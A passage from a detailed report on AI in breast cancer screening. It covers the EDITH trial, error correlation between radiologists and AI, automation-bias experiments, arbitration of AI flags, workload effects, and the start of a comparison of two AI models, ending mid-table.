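EDITH's main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. An AI arm passes on recalls if it leads to no more than 2 extra per 1,000 women. For detection, the researchers want to know whether AI finds at least 1 more cancer per 1,000, a figure they took from MASAI. That target is high for the second-reader arm. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing a radiologist with AI led to only 0.2 more cancers being found per 1,000 women. If the same happened in Britain, AI would be a good replacement for the second reader but would still miss EDITH's target. The gain in Britain could be larger, since in the English simulation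 by Kelly and colleagues, the pair with AI flagged a net 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women before arbitration.

The researchers will do the first analysis before they have data on interval cancers, a secondary outcome. They plan to enrol women until November 2028 and follow them for at least three years or until their next screen, so full results on interval cancers are unlikely before the end of 2031. Those results should be much more precise than MASAI's. MASAI's control group had 93 interval cancers. At the same rate, each arm of this trial, with about 220,000 women, would have nearly 400, and Britain's three-year gap between screens should add more.

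EDITH can therefore show whether a human and AI protect women as well as two humans do in the same programme. If the researchers also publish each reader's verdict on the women who later develop cancer, others could calculate how strongly errors correlate within each kind of pair, using the same definition of a missed cancer. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

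### Better results without more independence

As the German study suggested, a programme can find more cancers with AI mainly because the AI is more sensitive, even if it makes many of the same mistakes as the radiologists. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss 12%. If an AI system that misses 10% replaces one of them and the correlation stays at 0.5, the pair misses 8%. Even if the correlation rose to 0.6, the pair would miss about 9%, so it would still find more cancers than the two radiologists, although its misses would be less independent than theirs.

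The AI's sensitivity could explain ScreenTrustCAD's result, in which the first radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers and the two radiologists found 250. The AI flagged 246 of the 269 cancers found by at least one of the three readers. The first radiologist flagged at most 242, because 19 were flagged only by the AI and 8 only by the second radiologist. How independent the readers were depends on how many cancers each radiologist missed. If each missed 50, the correlation was 0.24 between the two radiologists and 0.13 between the first radiologist and the AI. If each missed 63, roughly the German rate, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.09 and 0.08. The totals of 250 and 261 fit both cases, and neither includes the cancers that all three readers missed.

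MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC provide even less evidence about independence, because many of their radiologists saw the AI's output while they were still deciding. These studies measured how well humans and AI work together, which is the most important information for deciding whether a programme should adopt a system.

Independence between the AI's mistakes and the radiologist's matters more once the system is in use, because the AI's accuracy can change. In London, Kelly and colleagues had to reset the threshold of Google's system within weeks, partly because of newer X-ray machines. Suppose an AI that misses 10% of cancers is paired with a radiologist who misses 20%. Together they would miss 8% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, or 2% if their mistakes are unrelated, and either pair might look excellent in a trial. If a change like the one in London then doubled the AI's miss rate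 to 20%, the first pair would miss 12% of cancers and the second 4%.

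## Does a radiologist who sees the AI's answer stop being an independent reader?

Two readers who don't see each other's findings can still miss the same hard-to-detect cancers, but a radiologist who sees the software's marks before deciding may also copy its mistakes. This is called automation bias, an idea that comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

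Automation bias covers two errors. A radiologist may accept a wrong flag and recall a healthy woman. Or the AI may mark nothing, and the radiologist may relax and overlook a cancer they would otherwise have noticed. Only the second error creates a joint miss, so a radiologist who rejects every false flag can still add little protection against the AI's misses.

### Ten readers and an eye tracker

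*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), published in full in *Radiology* in July, measured both errors. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with marks from Lunit's AI system. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

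| Median reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found 10 of the 14 AI-missed cancers alone, but only 5 or 6 when the AI's marks were on the screen. Readers would get this result if they took the absence of an AI mark to mean no cancer about 45% of the time and otherwise read as usual. That is close to the 50% rate of copying that nuclear engineers call "high dependence".

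Eye tracking showed that on cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. They seem to have searched a little less, but a 6% drop in fixations is small next to the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers fixated.

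Wrong flags did much less damage. Readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged than they had without AI. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas with scores of 10 to 35. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her without AI, and two did with it. These readers may have relied on the low scores as a sign that the areas were probably harmless, rather than disregarded the AI.

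The experiment does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of reading a second time, because everyone read without AI first and no group read twice without it. If readers simply became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise, as they did. This could explain part of the 32-point drop in sensitivity, though probably not all of it. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, and more practice might make them warier or more trusting.

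### Does experience protect?

In the best-known earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

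| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they overstate the harm in two ways. A radiologist who picks the wrong category hasn't necessarily missed a cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same decision. Dratsch and colleagues also compared ratings made after right suggestions with ratings made after wrong ones, rather than with ratings made without AI. If right suggestions improved the ratings, part of the difference comes from that improvement.

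Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

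Experience therefore seems to protect radiologists fairly well against wrong flags. It may protect them less when the AI fails to flag a cancer, since the ten British readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but has no particular spot to check when the AI marks nothing.

### Following a human or following an AI

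A radiologist might also defer to a colleague, so the fair comparison is between a second reader who has seen an AI's verdict and one who has seen a human's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each woman, they saw the first reader's marks, which came at random from either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. The second reader could accept, remove or add marks, and their decision was final, without arbitration.

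| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| First verdicts overturned | about 20% | about 7% |

Second readers overturned the AI far more often than they overturned human first readers, partly because the AI raised more false alarms. Even after the researchers adjusted for whether the first verdict was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. This may reflect healthy scepticism towards the AI, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

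Wrong flags were again easier to correct than missed cancers. Second readers removed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms, or 49%, but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed, or 38%. (The study counted each breast separately, once for every second reader.)

The final sensitivity was lower when the AI read first because radiologists removed some of its correct marks, not because of automation bias. The published percentages imply that second readers missed 29 of 196 cancers after an AI reading and 16 of 172 after a human one. In 13 of those 29 cases, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the radiologist removed the mark. The other 16 were joint misses, as were all 16 in the human group, so the joint miss rate was 8% with AI and 9% with a human. Radiologists who saw the AI's verdict therefore shared no more misses with it than with a colleague whose verdict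 they saw. The experiment can't show whether reading blind would have reduced both figures, because every second reader saw the first verdict.

### The older software marked nearly everyone

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible cancers on mammograms, in 1998. By 2008 American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that radiologists who used CAD were less accurate overall. In CADET II, a British trial published in 2008, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers, though with slightly more recalls. But in 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared American mammograms read with and without CAD and found no improvement in accuracy.

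*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 test, suggests why. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and at least one mark in 82% of the healthy women, but it marked the right place in only 16 of 31 interval cancers. A radiologist could therefore learn little from either a mark or its absence. With the marks, 19 radiologists identified cancers in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings instead of 17%.

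Modern systems are much more selective. The one in ScreenTrustCAD flagged about 6% of women. Both a flag and the absence of one are now worth taking seriously, which makes the second kind of automation bias more tempting. Suppose 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, and an AI flags 90% of the cancers and 6% of the healthy women. A woman it doesn't flag then has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of having cancer.

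A radiologist who relaxes when the AI flags nothing will therefore nearly always be right. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only about 4 cancers that this AI had missed. At the rates in the eye-tracking experiment, the radiologist would catch about 3 of them without AI and 1 or 2 with it. Missing roughly one more cancer a year would not show up in anyone's personal results, and the radiologist might not learn of the missed cancer until the woman's next screen, if at all.

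### Can the laboratory and the screening programmes both be right?

These experiments are small, their test sets contain a high proportion of cancers, and their designers chose or invented many of the AI's errors. Radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM could see AI output, and they found more cancers in both studies. One could reasonably conclude that automation bias is mostly a laboratory problem.

The evidence from clinical use is mixed, though. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American practice where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Results for the 24,520 women seen after the practice introduced the AI system Transpara were not significantly better than for the 21,630 seen before. At around 5 cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have had only a little over 100 cancers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate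 benefit.

Laboratory conditions may also understate the problem. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. In the eye-tracking experiment, two thirds of the women had cancer, which probably kept readers more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

Arithmetic shows that both sets of results can be true. Suppose the AI flags 900 of 1,000 cancers and misses 100, and a radiologist working alone finds 81% of the flagged cancers and 71% of the missed ones. With AI, the radiologist finds only 39% of the cancers the AI missed, as in the experiment. For the flagged cancers, we assume that the AI's marks raise detection from 81% to 86%.

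| | Radiologist reads blind | Radiologist sees the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 900 the AI flagged | 729 | 774 |
| Found among the 100 the AI missed | 71 | 39 |
| Found by the radiologist in total | 800 | 813 |
| Missed by both | 29 | 61 |

The radiologist finds 13 more cancers with AI, even though the number that both miss more than doubles. A detection gain of only 3.6 percentage points among the cancers the AI flags would offset the extra misses. If the AI missed 35% of cancers, as it did in the experiment's test set, the gain would have to be about 17 points. An experiment built around AI errors and a programme in which such errors are rare can therefore produce opposite results that are both correct.

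Data from ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists first read blind, allow a rough check for double reading. At least one of its two radiologists flagged 23 cancers that the AI missed, while the AI flagged 19 that both radiologists missed. If seeing that the AI had flagged nothing had made the radiologists miss 45% of the 23, they would have missed about 10 more cancers. The true number would probably be smaller, because for some of those cancers both radiologists would have had to be misled. If they had also accepted all 19 of the AI's correct flags, they would still have found more cancers than they did without the AI.

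The same mechanism probably causes both the gains and the losses. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better with AI and spent more time looking at areas that contained lesions. Gommers, who worked on the study, told DOTmed that low AI scores seemed to reassure readers and help them read normal cases faster. This saves time when a woman is healthy but risks missing a cancer that the AI scored low.

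A programme that counts only the cancers it finds would see the gain of 13 in the table but not the extra joint misses. Whether those misses matter depends on what the AI is for. If it is there only to help the radiologist, 813 is better than 800. But if the programme counts the AI as a second reader, the relevant number is how many cancers both of them miss, which is 29 when the radiologist reads blind and 61 when the radiologist sees the marks.

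### Which remedies work?

An experiment led by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives little support to the obvious remedy, which is to have radiologists read the mammogram before they see the AI's answer. Yet Pesapane recommends this remedy in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and calls it the cheapest protection available.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step without telling the radiologists. When radiologists saw the wrong suggestion first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they judged the mammogram before seeing the suggestion, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). The two counts are not strictly comparable, because radiologists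 might have chosen the wrong category in some of the 65 cases even without the AI. Judging first may therefore protect even less than the comparison suggests.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's answer does little good unless the radiologist's first answer counts. In ScreenTrustCAD, if a radiologist flagged a woman's images without seeing the AI's result, her case went to arbitration whatever the AI had found. Arbitrators may still defer to the AI, but the flag at least ensures that someone looks again. PRAIM's safety net could likewise prompt a radiologist to add a flag but not to drop one.

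A programme could make this a general rule by allowing radiologists to add flags, but not withdraw them, after seeing the AI's answer. More cases would then go to arbitration, since radiologists could no longer use the AI to dismiss their own false alarms. No trial seems to have tested this rule directly. The nearest evidence is the Dutch comparison of human readers, in which blinding raised the programme's sensitivity. The rule also wouldn't prevent social loafing by radiologists who know that the AI will check the case too.

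If second readers do see the first verdict, it is probably better to tell them whether it came from an AI or a human. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they didn't.

Another approach is to show radiologists the AI's confidence level. Dratsch suggested this as a safeguard in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, along with teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports a December conference result for a system that sorts AI predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. Radiologists are told to rely on their own judgment for the uncertain ones. Sensitivity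 was 95% with this system, 73% with standard AI and 62% without AI, and specificity did not differ significantly.

It is too early to rely on this. About a third of the women whom readers cleared without AI had cancer, so the test set was very different from ordinary screening. The display helps when the AI is unsure about the cancers it misses, but if the AI confidently puts a cancer among the "reliable negatives", the radiologist has even more reason to relax.

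Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, have similar difficulties. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, to 18% when the AI came first and 17% when it came second. But the session with heatmaps came last for every radiologist and used the same 200 mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

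The third option is to lower the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. Readers seem better at rejecting wrong flags than at noticing missing ones, so Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should prioritize reducing misses without adding marks. A given system can't do both, because a lower threshold produces more marks. Readers also take longer when there are more marks. In the eye-tracking study, they spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with at least four marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

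The older software shows the risk of lowering the threshold too far. When most healthy women get a mark, radiologists have to dismiss nearly all the marks and will sometimes dismiss a real cancer. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers rejected 13 correct flags from an AI that had also flagged more than a quarter of the healthy breasts. A moderately lower threshold is probably worthwhile if radiologists see the marks, but nobody has established how low it should be.

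Of these remedies, a blind first reading that counts has the best support. It doesn't depend on the AI detecting its own mistakes, and it records what the radiologist would have decided alone, so a programme can calculate how many misses the radiologist and the AI share. The programme would still need to check the AI separately. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local mammograms, because even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update makes it worse.

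### What happens to the radiologist's own skill

Blind reading protects the pair only while the radiologist still reads well alone. The main evidence that AI might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that measured the loss of skill directly.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before then, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%).

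Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of six percentage points, but the study compared two periods, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload might have contributed. It also ended in March 2022, only about three months after the centres began using AI, which is very quick for experts to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. They may instead have become used to the software pointing things out and paid less attention when it was off. That would also be bad for patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

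Nobody knows whether the same happens in mammography. If a radiologist's sensitivity fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 80% to about 63%. Paired with an AI that misses 10% of cancers, and assuming the two make unrelated mistakes, the radiologist and the AI would together miss 3.7% of cancers instead of 2%. Radiologists who read blind every day keep practising without the AI's answer, and a programme that records their blind verdicts could detect a decline as it happened. A programme whose radiologists always see the AI's marks would have to switch the AI off for a random sample of mammograms to detect one.

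## Who prevails when the human and the AI disagree?

In blind reading, the AI and the radiologist reach their verdicts separately, and arbitrators decide when the verdicts differ. If the arbitrators dismiss every cancer that only the AI flagged, the programme gains nothing from the AI's independence. Warren and colleagues measured how many such cancers arbitrators accepted, using Google's system and the records of 45,602 women from two London centres.

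The researchers compared the two people who had originally read each woman's mammogram with a pair in which AI replaced the second reader. Whenever a pair's verdicts called for arbitration under the centre's rules, two of 22 accredited readers decided the case afresh. There were 8,732 arbitrations in all. The arbitrators saw the mammogram, any earlier one, the first reader's notes, and either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn, but not the AI's scores.

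| Cancers | Human pair: flagged | Human pair: recalled after arbitration | Reader and AI: flagged | Reader and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 found at this screen | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| 136 interval cancers | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| 235 found at the next screen | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
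| All 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

The pair with AI flagged 70 more cancers than the human pair, but arbitration cut the difference to 9, which could be due to chance. Specificity was also about the same (96.8% against 96.5%). AI could therefore replace the second reader without any apparent loss, but after arbitration there was little prospect of finding many cancers years earlier.

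Some of the losses reflect inconsistent arbitration. Doctors had recalled all 352 women in the first row at the time, which is how they found the cancers. The new arbitrators, looking at the same images, dismissed 26 of these women in the human pair. They may have been less cautious because no woman's care depended on their decision.

The arbitrators upheld a smaller share of the flags from the pair with AI when the cancer had not been detected at the original screen. They upheld 21 of the 51 interval and next-screen cancers that the human pair had flagged (41%), but only 31 of the 124 that the reader and AI had flagged (25%). If they had upheld both pairs' flags at 41%, the pair with AI would have found about 20 more of these cancers.

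When arbitrators accept few of the AI's flags, most of the benefit of independent errors is lost. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of 100 cancers and an AI misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, the AI flags 18 of the radiologist's 20. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it flags 12. Arbitrators who accept all these flags would bring the number of cancers detected to 98 or 92, so six more are detected when the misses are unrelated. If they accept only a quarter, the totals are 84.5 and 83, a difference of 1.5.

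Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell estimated how good arbitrators would have to be for AI to improve detection. They simulated arbitration of 20,120 Australian mammograms on which a radiologist and an AI disagreed. Even arbitrators who recognised every cancer would have raised detection only from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 women. If arbitrators kept all the cancers that the programme had originally found, they would also have to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers for the researchers to be confident of any improvement. In London, arbitrators recalled 12 (27%) of the 44 interval cancers that the reader or the AI had flagged.

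### Were the arbitrators wrong?

The London arbitrators dismissed 93 women whom the AI had correctly flagged as having cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 turned up at the next screen. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 cases:

- In 36, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
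- In 20, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one of them correctly.

An arbitrator who dismisses a misplaced mark has judged that spot correctly, so it would be unfair to call all 93 dismissals mistakes.

The other 48 are harder to excuse, but the arbitrators often had an earlier mammogram to refer to, which Google's system doesn't use. About three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all women at arbitration in the AI group. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so dismissing a flag for that reason is sensible, though it will sometimes miss a slow-growing cancer.

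Many of these cancers may also have been invisible to a human, even with their location marked. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in 82 of them (69%). If an AI flags such a mammogram, arbitrators can accept the flag only by trusting the AI over their own reading of the image.

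The London figures provide a rough test of whether arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags too readily. They dismissed AI flags for 2,400 women, of whom 93 (3.9%) had cancer. When both readers were human, they dismissed flags for about the same number of women, of whom 56 (2.3%) had cancer. Dismissals of AI flags were therefore wrong more often. But if we count only the cancers that the AI marked in the right place, its figure falls to between 2.0% and 2.4%, depending on how we count nine cancers with no recorded location. Nobody checked whether the human readers had also marked the wrong place, so their figure might fall too. Misplaced marks seem to account for much of the difference, so less of it could be due to prejudice against the AI.

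The arbitrators also spared 2,307 healthy women a recall that the AI had recommended, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. Simply letting the AI prevail would be a poor trade, since after arbitration either pair in this study recalled only four or five healthy women for each cancer found.

### AI flags in Stockholm, Aberdeen and Germany

The London arbitrations were a reconstruction, but in ScreenTrustCAD the arbitrators' decisions determined which women came back for tests. Dembrower and colleagues later compared those decisions by who had flagged the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

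| Flagged by | Recalled after arbitration | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Arbitrators were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist alone as a woman flagged by the AI alone. But among the women they recalled, those flagged by the AI alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, arbitrators recalled her more than half the time, and only 1 in 40 of the women recalled in this group had cancer.

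This suggests that arbitrators demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag from AI than on one from a radiologist. If so, they could have found more cancers by recalling more of the women flagged by AI and fewer of those flagged by radiologists.

But these percentages cover only the women whom arbitrators recalled, and under-use depends on the women they dismissed. Suppose arbitrators recall any woman whose chance of cancer seems above 2%, whether the AI or a radiologist flagged her. If the AI flags a few alarming tumours and many obviously harmless spots, arbitrators will recall few of those women and find cancer in many of them. If radiologists mostly flag doubtful cases with a chance of around 3%, arbitrators will recall many women and find cancer in few. The same standard can therefore produce the results in both of the first two rows. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that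 AI-flagged mammograms may contain signs less obvious to a radiologist.

ScreenTrustCAD's main results imply that 1,898 women were flagged by the AI alone, and that arbitrators dismissed 1,811 of them. Follow-up will show how many of those 1,811 developed cancer. If their cancer rate is higher than that of women dismissed after a radiologist's flag, that would be good evidence that the arbitrators discarded useful information.

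Aberdeen produced nearly the same pattern with a different AI system. In a study of 10,889 women, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had two or three arbitrators look again whenever the AI wanted a recall and ordinary double reading had ended without one. German arbitrators in the study by Lehnen and colleagues were much more willing to act on AI flags:

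| Place | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 |

For every 1,000 AI flags, German radiologists recalled 173 women and found 12 cancers, while those in Stockholm recalled 46 and found 10. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different AI systems and thresholds, and the numbers of cancers are small. Still, if arbitrators in Stockholm had been dismissing many visible cancers, we would expect the German radiologists, who acted on the AI's flags more often, to have found many more.

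The Aberdeen arbitrators recorded why they dismissed 1,290 flags. In 54% of cases the mammogram had not changed notably since the previous one, in 30% the marked area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcified blood vessels. The arbitrators saw no lesion in only 2.4%. These reasons are specific and don't express general distrust of the AI, although a radiologist who distrusts it could also give them. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration without a recall, so the AI's flag sometimes led people to reverse a joint human decision.

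An experiment can separate distrust of the AI from differences between the flagged women by assigning the first reader at random, as Sossavi and colleagues did. Their second readers removed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI. The second readers knew the source in only seven of these cases. In the other six, they saw the same kind of box without being told who had drawn it. If distrust of machines were the main cause, we would expect more of the removals when the source was known. Thirteen cases can't settle this, but they suggest that the AI's marks were less convincing in themselves, perhaps because the boxes were imprecise or other boxes on the same mammogram were plainly wrong.

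Arbitrators therefore probably under-use AI flags somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that trusting the AI more would be enough to recover most of the lost cancers.

### Fewer readings, more arguments

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of first-stage readings at both London centres. The AI could not process 8.7% of the women, for example because they had implants or an unusual number of images. Those women would still need two human readers, so the real reduction would be 46%.

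Arbitration moved in the other direction, by very different amounts:

| | Arbitrations, human pair | Arbitrations, reader and AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre that arbitrates only disagreements | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre that arbitrates every recall | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

The 142% increase looks large because that centre started with so few arbitrations. It would have 1,267 more arbitrations but 23,019 fewer readings. The AI would save time there unless an arbitration took as long as 18 readings. At the other centre, the threshold is 40 readings.

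Warren and colleagues report time savings of 36% and 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. But under that assumption, their counts of readings and arbitrations give savings of only about 33% and 34%. This is close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated from five English services, and a saving of a third is probably the safer figure for planning.

The assumption that an arbitration takes as much time as five readings may be too pessimistic for AI flags. In Aberdeen, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less and about 90% took a minute or less, while an ordinary reading takes 59 seconds on average. Even with two or three arbitrators present, their combined time is usually less than that of five readings. Arbitrators recalled 0.8% of the women whose cases they reviewed in 30 seconds or less and 31% of those whose cases took more than two minutes. This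 is probably because suspicious cases take longer to discuss, not because a longer look creates suspicion, so speed alone is not evidence of carelessness.

Time also isn't interchangeable between staff. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. Using AI as a reader in such a service would save radiographers' time but take up more of the radiologists' time, and radiologists may be the staff it is short of.

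### Trusting a blank mammogram and doubting a mark

Radiologists in the automation bias experiments relied on AI too much, while arbitrators seem to rely on it too little. These findings are compatible because the most harmful automation bias occurred during the initial reading, in cases where the AI had marked nothing, whereas arbitrators come in later and usually judge something the AI has marked.

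Radiologists learn from experience to trust the absence of an AI mark and to doubt a mark that no colleague supports. With a good AI system, perhaps 1 in 1,200 women without a mark has cancer. Among women whom only the AI flagged in Stockholm, arbitration and further tests found cancer in 1 in 100. In London, 93% of cases that reached arbitration were women without cancer, so arbitrators get frequent practice in deciding against recall.

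If the AI misses a cancer, a radiologist who sees that it flagged nothing may miss the cancer too. If only the AI finds a cancer, the arbitrators may dismiss it. Trusting the AI when it flags nothing and doubting it when it alone flags a case are both reasonable habits, but they don't cancel out, because both lead to fewer recalls. A programme can prevent the first error by having radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, but the second can still happen because someone has to judge the AI's flags.

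Arbitrators can be made to take flags more seriously if the AI produces fewer of them. PRAIM's safety net covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. Based on figures from Eisemann and colleagues, 24% of the alerts radiologists saw led to a recall, and 38% of the women recalled had cancer. The Aberdeen system flagged 14.6% of all women for recall, so its arbitrators had far more weak flags to sort through. A higher threshold would make the flags more credible, but the AI would then miss some of the hidden cancers it was added to find.

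Showing the score would avoid that trade-off. The London arbitrators saw the same kind of box whether the AI's score was just above the threshold or far above it. Warren and colleagues suggest several changes that the study did not test. These include displaying a confidence value for each box and the type of lesion, letting the AI use earlier mammograms, and perhaps recalling the highest-scoring women without arbitration. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which flagged women had cancer. This feedback seems especially useful because only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and 15 of the 21 who answered a survey at the end only "somewhat trusted" it.

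A dismissed flag could also still be useful. Among women with no cancer found at the original screen, 3.4% of those whose AI flags the London arbitrators dismissed had a cancer diagnosed by the end of the next screening round, compared with 0.8% overall. The dismissed flags therefore identified women at about four times the usual risk. Arbitrators currently choose between recalling such a woman now and inviting her again in three years. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups, which would let a programme use the AI's information without recalling everyone it flags.

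Humans will settle the disputed cases in the British EDITH trial, so its second-reader arm will test the arbitrators as well as the AI. If that arm finds no more cancers than two human readers do, the researchers will need to know how many cancers the AI flagged, where it placed its marks and why the arbitrators dismissed those marks. Without those records, the researchers could conclude that the AI missed cancers that it had flagged but the arbitrators had dismissed.

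## Can two different AI systems check each other's mammogram readings?

A screening programme short of radiologists could have two AI systems from different makers do the two readings, hoping that each would catch what the other missed. Radiologists would see only the mammograms that at least one system flagged. Most screening studies have tested a single system, so they can't show whether two systems would miss different cancers.

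### Two models on the same Norwegian mammograms

Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Two Deep Learning–based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection*, ran two models on 129,434 BreastScreen Norway mammograms from 2008 to 2018. One was Lunit's commercial system. The Norwegian Computing Center built the other and trained it on 600,000 examinations from the same programme, according to RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads*. The training data did not include the test mammograms.

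The researchers used two thresholds. At the strict one, each model flagged the 3.2% of mammograms with the highest scores, the same share that radiologists had recalled. At the loose one, each flagged 11.1%, the share that had gone to arbitration. The trade-press summary *AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms* gives some of the overlap between the models, and the rest of this table follows from it:

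| | 741 cancers found at screening, strict | 741 cancers found at screening, loose | 208 interval cancers, loose |
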